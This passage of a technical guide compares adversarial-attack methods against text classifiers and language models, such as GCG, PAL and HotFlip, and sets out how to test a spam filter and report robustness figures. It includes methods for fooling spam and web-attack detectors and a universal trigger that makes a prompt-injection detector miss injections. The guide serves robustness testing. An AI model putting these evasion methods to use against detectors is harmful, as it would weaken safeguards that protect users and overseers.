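| PAL | Yes | About 3 | GCG with a different way of sampling candidates |
| MAC | Yes | About 3.5 | GCG that carries over part of earlier gradients |
| GCG | Yes | About 4.5 | – |
| RAL | No | About 5 | PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient |
| HotFlip | Yes | Last | Takes the best estimated swap without testing it |

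GBDA and PEZ, which optimise continuous numbers and convert them to tokens, also came near the bottom.

A difference between two average ranks has to exceed 1.48 to be statistically significant in this test. GCG leads gradient-free RAL by only about 0.5, which is not significant. But GCG and RAL differ in several ways, and PAL is a better match for RAL. The gap between PAL and RAL is about 2, which suggests that the gradient helps.

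That conclusion is less secure than it seems, because the threshold of 1.48 is based on all 180 tasks being independent, and many repeat the same request on the same model from a different starting point. The threshold rises as the number of independent tasks falls. Counting each of the 60 combinations of model and request once would raise it to about 2.6, more than the gap between PAL and RAL.

The number of rounds also differs. GCG's original settings use 500 rounds with 512 candidates each. The same compute allows about 2,000 rounds of PAL, which tests 128 candidates per round, or 8,000 rounds of RAL, which tests 32. RAL's candidates are less promising on average, but it has many more chances to improve the string. GCG also picks candidates at random from a long shortlist, so the gradient guides it only loosely. Both points help explain why RAL came so close to GCG.

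The ranking changed somewhat with the compute budget. PAL was first and HotFlip last at all three smaller budgets that Ben-Tov and Sharif checked, but at a thirtieth of the full budget, the full ranking had a correlation of only 0.58 with the ranking at the full budget. BEAST and another beam search did better at small budgets because they lowered the loss quickly and then stopped improving. They also finish after a fixed number of steps and used less than a tenth of the full budget, so the methods had the same compute limit but didn't all use the same amount.

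Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on four embedding models, which search engines use to match passages to queries. Each method added 30 tokens to a passage to make it rank highly for queries on a chosen topic. The three best of the 14 methods all used gradients: PAL (average rank 2.31), MAC (2.48) and GCG (3.14). The ranking of all 14 correlated at 0.94 with the ranking on chat models.

RAL doesn't need gradients, but in the chat-model test it needs the model's raw scores for the tokens of the chosen answer, and a service that returns only text doesn't provide them. For a classifier, label probabilities would be enough, so a tester who can see those could use the same kind of search.

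Both benchmarks measure how well a method lowers a loss. On the chat models, methods that reached a lower loss also tended to produce more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings. Neither benchmark tests label preservation, because the methods could add almost any tokens and the tasks had no correct label to preserve. The ranking may also not apply to word substitution, where an attack chooses among perhaps 50 substitutes per word instead of tens of thousands of tokens. Such an attack can test a much larger share of its options directly, so it has less need for a gradient to narrow them down.

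## Choosing a method, running the test and reporting it

A developer with full access to a spam filter could run any of these methods on it, but the best choice depends on the purpose of the test. An attack that needs 5,000 queries per message may reveal a serious weakness, but a spammer who can send only a few trial messages couldn't carry out that attack.

### Four purposes

To estimate how a model would do against the strongest attacker, testers should use all the access they have, try several different methods, and count a text as broken if any method succeeds. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev this way, a model that returns a choice, a yes-or-no judgement or a score instead of written text. On spam detection in text messages, TextFooler fooled Jev on 11.3% of the messages it had classified correctly. Charmer, which searches for effective changes to single characters,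 fooled it on 83.5%. The paper then counted only the successes for which two other language models both gave the edited message its original label. This lowered the rates to 2.1% for TextFooler and 50.5% for Charmer. The Charmer figure may be too low, because a misspelling that fools Jev can also fool the models used to check it.

A tester imitating a realistic outsider first writes down what that person could see. The attacker in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) gets only the model's labels and 50 texts of the kind it classifies, with no probabilities, gradients or architectural details. For a spammer, the label is whether a message reaches a test account, and the query budget is the number of trial messages the provider tolerates. Label-only search, rewriting with a language model and search on a surrogate all fit these limits, but texts found on a surrogate can work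 much less well on the target. Of Charmer's texts that had passed the label check, 93.1% fooled Jev, but only 12.9% to 28.2% fooled five other models.

For training examples, speed and correct labels matter more than a high success rate, so A2T uses strict filters and ranks words by gradient. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes training the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on character edits that were not allowed to create new English words. Banning new words was especially useful in training.

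Testers should also keep at least one kind of attack out of training. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a reward model on different edits and then tried to make it score a bad answer above a good one. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded.

| Training | Random edits | HotFlip | Words from a masked language model |
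|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| On random edits | 29.7% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| On HotFlip's edits | 30.3% | 42.0% | 89.7% |

Training on gradient-based edits gave broader protection here, but neither kind of training helped much against the masked language model. The advantage didn't hold for a model that ranks search results. Training that model on HotFlip's edits lowered the success rate of random edits only from 94.2% to 85.2%, while training it on random edits lowered the rate to 30.2%.

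Finally, a developer may want to find errors that people can understand and repair. A high success rate is less useful for this than a simple edit that causes errors in many texts for the same reason, such as Ribeiro and colleagues' replacement rules. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example from web security in *WADBERT*, which presents a classifier of the same name that detects malicious requests to websites. A request carries named values whose order doesn't normally affect what the request does. Reversing the order lowered the F1 scores of six other detectors by 4.3 to 11.4 points on one dataset. This test needs no search or queries, and it makes the repair clear. WADBERT reads each value separately and averages the results, so the order cannot affect its output.

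### Matching the method to the access

Lan and colleagues counted the queries that several methods used on the same 488 cases. The averages were 11 for the paraphraser SCPN, 115 for DeepWordBug, 329 for TextFooler, 2,027 for particle swarm search and 5,756 for Charmer. The figures in the next table also come from studies that used other texts and models, so they are only a rough guide to scale.

| Method family | Access to the target | Typical cost per text | Fluency | Risk of a changed label |
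|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase and rewriting | None, or labels | 1 to 11 queries | Usually good | Moderate to high |
| Inserted sentences | None, or answers | 0 to 5 queries | Good if people correct them | Low if the label depends on what a text contains; high for sentiment |
| Misspellings | Scores | 100 to 6,000 queries | Visible errors | Low while readers recognise the words |
| Word substitution with scores | Scores | 20 to 1,100 queries; far more for swarm search | Mixed | Lower with synonym embeddings; high when a model fills a gap |
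| Word substitution with labels | Labels | 50 to 1,000 queries, sometimes more | Mixed | Moderate to high |
| Token search with gradients | Parameters | About 1,300 forward passes for ten rounds of GCG | Gibberish unless constrained | Depends on the permitted tokens |
| Optimisation in embedding space | Parameters | Computation of 1,900 to 3,000 queries | Fair with a fluency term | High |
| Search on surrogates | None, or labels at the end | 0 to 20 queries, plus the search | As for the method used | As for the method used |

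A tester with little time could start with one paraphrase per text and a ranked word search, then add a gradient-based method if the parameters are available. Roth and colleagues note that a masked language model's suggestions depend on the surrounding text, so the tester can't store a word's substitutes and reuse them. They also note that look-alike characters can be nearly invisible or very obvious depending on the font, so raters should see messages in the font recipients would see.

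### A worked test of a spam filter

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company's filter correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test messages. A tester runs a word-substitution search on those 900, with at most 500 queries per message, and the search changes the filter's answer on 300.

- Attack success rate: 300 / 900 = 33.3%.
- Accuracy under attack: (900 − 300) / 1,000 = 60%.

Raters then read the 300 edited messages without seeing the filter's answers. They give the original label to 240.

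- Valid success rate: 240 / 900 = 26.7%.
- Accuracy under valid attacks: (900 − 240) / 1,000 = 66%.

The other 60 messages now count as ones the filter withstood, which makes the filter look safer than it is. The search stopped at the first edit that changed the filter's answer. For one message, that edit may have turned "free loan" into "free advice", which made the message harmless. The next candidate might have been "free credit", which would have fooled the filter while keeping the message spam, but the search never tried it.

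A better procedure is to reject the 60 invalid edits and let the search continue with the remaining query budget. If it finds valid edits for 25 of those messages, the valid success rate rises to 265 / 900 = 29.4%, and accuracy falls to 63.5%.

Lan and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. On the spam task, Charmer fooled Jev in 81 of 97 cases, but only 49 of its texts passed the label check. Seven other methods fooled Jev in no additional cases, but they produced valid texts for four cases where Charmer's had failed the check. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, Charmer alone fooled Jev in 95.1% of cases, and all eight methods together did so in 99.5%. The share of cases with a valid text rose much more, from 28.4% with Charmer alone to 52.0% with all eight.

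An overall rate can also hide the figure that matters most. Suppose that 400 of the 900 messages are spam and 500 are legitimate, and that 180 of the 240 valid successes are on spam. The filter then lets through 45% of the edited spam, which is the only figure a spammer cares about, and blocks 12% of the edited legitimate mail.

If reading 300 messages is too much work, raters can read a random sample. If 80 of 100 sampled messages keep their label, the true share is probably between about 72% and 88%. The valid success rate would then be between 24% and 29%.

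### Errors in the count

Some evaluations count texts that the model already got wrong as successful attacks. In the example, this would add 100 messages to the 300 and give a success rate of 400 / 1,000 = 40%. A reader can often detect this error by checking whether the published figures are consistent. WADBERT's original accuracy on one dataset was 99.71%, and TextFooler succeeded on 15.83% of requests. Accuracy under attack should therefore be 99.71% × (1 − 0.1583) = 83.93%, and Luo and colleagues report 83.92%. On their second dataset, the results of all five attacks imply an original accuracy of about 99.3%, but the reported figure is 99.44%. Luo and colleagues may have attacked only a sample of the test set.

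Refusals cause a similar problem. Liang and colleagues left out inputs that a language model refused to answer, which is reasonable for comparing attacks. But if a company's filter lets a message through when the model refuses, the company should count a refusal on spam as a failure.

Some models also answer the same text differently from one run to the next. Lan and colleagues sent Jev the same requests eight times. It gave at least one wrong answer in 2.1% of the spam cases it had first got right, and in 10% of cases about security incidents. An attack that makes hundreds of queries will find some of these errors by chance, so testers should run both the original and the edited text again.

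### Unequal constraints

Large differences in the share of changed words, similarity scores or label-check results suggest that a comparison is unequal. For example, CLARE succeeded more often than TextFooler against WADBERT, but it changed 36.8% of the text, while TextFooler changed 7.1%.

If one attack preserves the correct label less often than another, checking labels can reverse their ranking. In one of Lan and colleagues' tasks, Jev judged from written notes whether a robot arm was holding an object securely and making progress. TextFooler fooled it in 80.8% of cases and DeepWordBug in 48.7%. After the label check, TextFooler's rate fell to 3.8% and DeepWordBug's to 33.3%. To compare two searches fairly, testers should give both the same permitted edits, filters and query budget.

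### Texts that change on the way to the model

As with GBDA, a search over tokens can succeed on an input that the model never receives, because the tokeniser may split the finished text into different tokens. The remedy is to run the finished text through the whole system and count only the attacks that succeed there.

Methods that don't use gradients can also introduce errors when they edit tokens. Morris and colleagues describe attacks that replaced part of "aren't" with a whole word and produced "aren'too".

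Other steps in the system may undo an edit. Before WADBERT classifies a request, it repeatedly decodes encoded characters and converts full-width letters to ordinary ones. An attack that relies on such characters could fool the classifier when it is tested alone but fail against the complete detector.

### Gradients that give no direction

A model sometimes resists gradient-based attacks only because its gradients are uninformative. Suppose a filter's raw score for the correct label is 20 points above its score for the other label. The probability of the wrong label is then about two in a billion, and the gradient of the usual loss is so small that the computer may round it to zero. The search then has no basis for choosing a token, even though a single swap might still change the filter's answer. Using the difference between the raw scores instead of the loss avoids this problem. Steps that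 block gradients altogether, such as rounding inside the model, need a different fix.

Researchers call this gradient masking. The 2019 survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* lists it as a reason gradient-based methods fail. Gradient masking is evident when a search without gradients succeeds more often than a gradient-based search under the same constraints, or when adversarial texts made using a surrogate model work better against the target than texts made using the target itself.

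*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) includes such a check. Attacks without gradients succeeded at rates between 18.7% and 31.5%, similar to or below the rates with gradients, and the paper concludes that the defence is genuine. However, the check is reliable only if the attacks are strong, because a weak search without gradients would also fail against a model with masked gradients.

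### Relying on one method or one budget

In Morris and colleagues' tests, a small sentiment model had 77.30% accuracy on unedited text, 64.57% under HotFlip and 2.23% under TextFooler. A tester could therefore have called it fairly robust or almost useless, depending on which attack they used. HotFlip had the stricter constraints, which probably explains much of the gap.

A small search budget can be just as misleading. Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever, a model that finds passages for a search query, to withstand random edits. The training cut the success rate of a search limited to about 8,000 candidate texts from 72.16% to 9.28%. With 16 times as many candidates, the search succeeded against the trained retriever 78.01% of the time. Testers should raise the budget until the success rate stops rising, or report the rate at several budgets.

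### Query counts and similarity scores in the WADBERT test

Luo and colleagues attacked WADBERT with five word-level methods. The table shows the results on one dataset. The A2T version in the last row ranks words by gradient and takes its substitutes from a masked language model.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Success | Queries | Text changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | No | 15.8% | 52.3 | 7.1% | 0.92 |
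| BERT-Attack | No | 16.6% | 107.8 | 8.3% | 0.92 |
| BAE | No | 20.7% | 19.3 | 8.3% | 0.87 |
| CLARE | No | 24.5% | 21.4 | 36.8% | 0.84 |
| A2T | Yes | 35.1% | 6.9 | 10.8% | 0.86 |

A2T seems to need about a third of BAE's queries, but Luo and colleagues warn against comparing its count directly with the others. A2T gets information from the gradient that the other methods have to obtain with queries. For example, ranking the words in a 15-word request by deletion takes 15 queries, so the same attack without gradients would need about 22, slightly more than BAE.

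Comparing methods by computation gives a different result. One gradient takes about as much work as three queries, so if A2T computes a single gradient, its total is equivalent to about ten queries. That figure is useful to a developer who pays for computing time, but not to an outsider, who can't obtain the gradient with any number of queries.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the gradient ranking explains A2T's higher success rate. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because A2T also changed more of the text than BAE did, and the two methods use different filters.

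The similarity scores are even harder to interpret. They come from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which compares the meaning of ordinary sentences, but a malicious request works only if a computer can execute it. An attack on a database may depend on an exact keyword or quotation mark, and the database may reject the request if the keyword is replaced with an English synonym. The encoder may still score the two versions as nearly identical, even though a detector could be right to classify the new one as harmless. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee valid syntax or a working attack.

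A better check would be to send each edited request to an isolated copy of a vulnerable website and see whether the attack still works. For spam, raters could check whether the offer still makes sense and whether a recipient could still act on it.

### Software

TextAttack suits tests that edit the words already in a text. The original release included 16 published attacks. Its *Attack Recipes API* now lists A2T and CheckList, a set of behavioural tests, and TextAttack has also added attacks that use imperceptible characters and attacks on Chinese text. The software keeps the original text alongside the tokens, which prevents errors like "aren'too". It can also generate training examples.

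TROPT searches for a string to insert at a marked place in a text. The tester chooses a model, a loss, a search method and the texts, and can change any one of these without changing the others. The library has 17 search methods and more than 40 ready-made combinations, including GCG and universal triggers for classifiers. It reports an error if the chosen search method needs access that the model doesn't provide. For instance, GCG needs token inputs and gradients, GBDA has to feed embeddings directly into the model, and one random search needs only text inputs and a loss. TROPT can also limit the computation and log each step.

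Ben-Tov and Sharif used TROPT to search for a single trigger that would make a detector miss prompt injections, texts with instructions meant to hijack an AI system. They optimised the trigger on 50 examples, and it also worked on the vast majority of new ones. TROPT doesn't cover attacks in which a language model rewrites the text. Neither library can determine whether the original label is still correct after the text changes, so human raters are still needed to check.

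### What a report should state

Someone who reads a robustness figure needs enough detail to repeat the test and to see what the search could have missed. A report should give:

- the version of the model, any steps that change the text before classification, and the date of the test if the model runs as an online service;
- the source and number of the texts, the model's accuracy on them, and the treatment of refusals;
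- the attacker's access, including any surrogate and the data used to train it;
- the permitted edits, every filter threshold, the software version and the number of random restarts;
- the query limit and the average number of queries, with gradient computations listed separately;
- the success rate and accuracy under attack, before and after the label check;
- the number of raters, the question they answered, the rule for unclear cases and their agreement on unedited texts.

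A report should define what it counts as a query. TextAttack stores the model's earlier answers and reuses them, which made one genetic search five times as fast, so the model can run far fewer times than the number of texts the search considers. Lan and colleagues count reused answers as queries. Average query counts should include failed searches, since these often use the most queries.

Some measures don't apply to every method. The share of changed words means little for a paraphrase, and *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), a study of detectors for machine-written text, omits it for methods that rewrite the whole text.

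*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* recommends reporting failed attacks along with the search used, because an attack may fail due to a weak search rather than a robust model. For the invented spam filter, an accurate statement is that a word-substitution search with at most 500 queries per message found a valid adversarial text for 26.7% of the 900 messages the filter had classified correctly. It would be wrong to write that the filter is robust on the other 73.3%.
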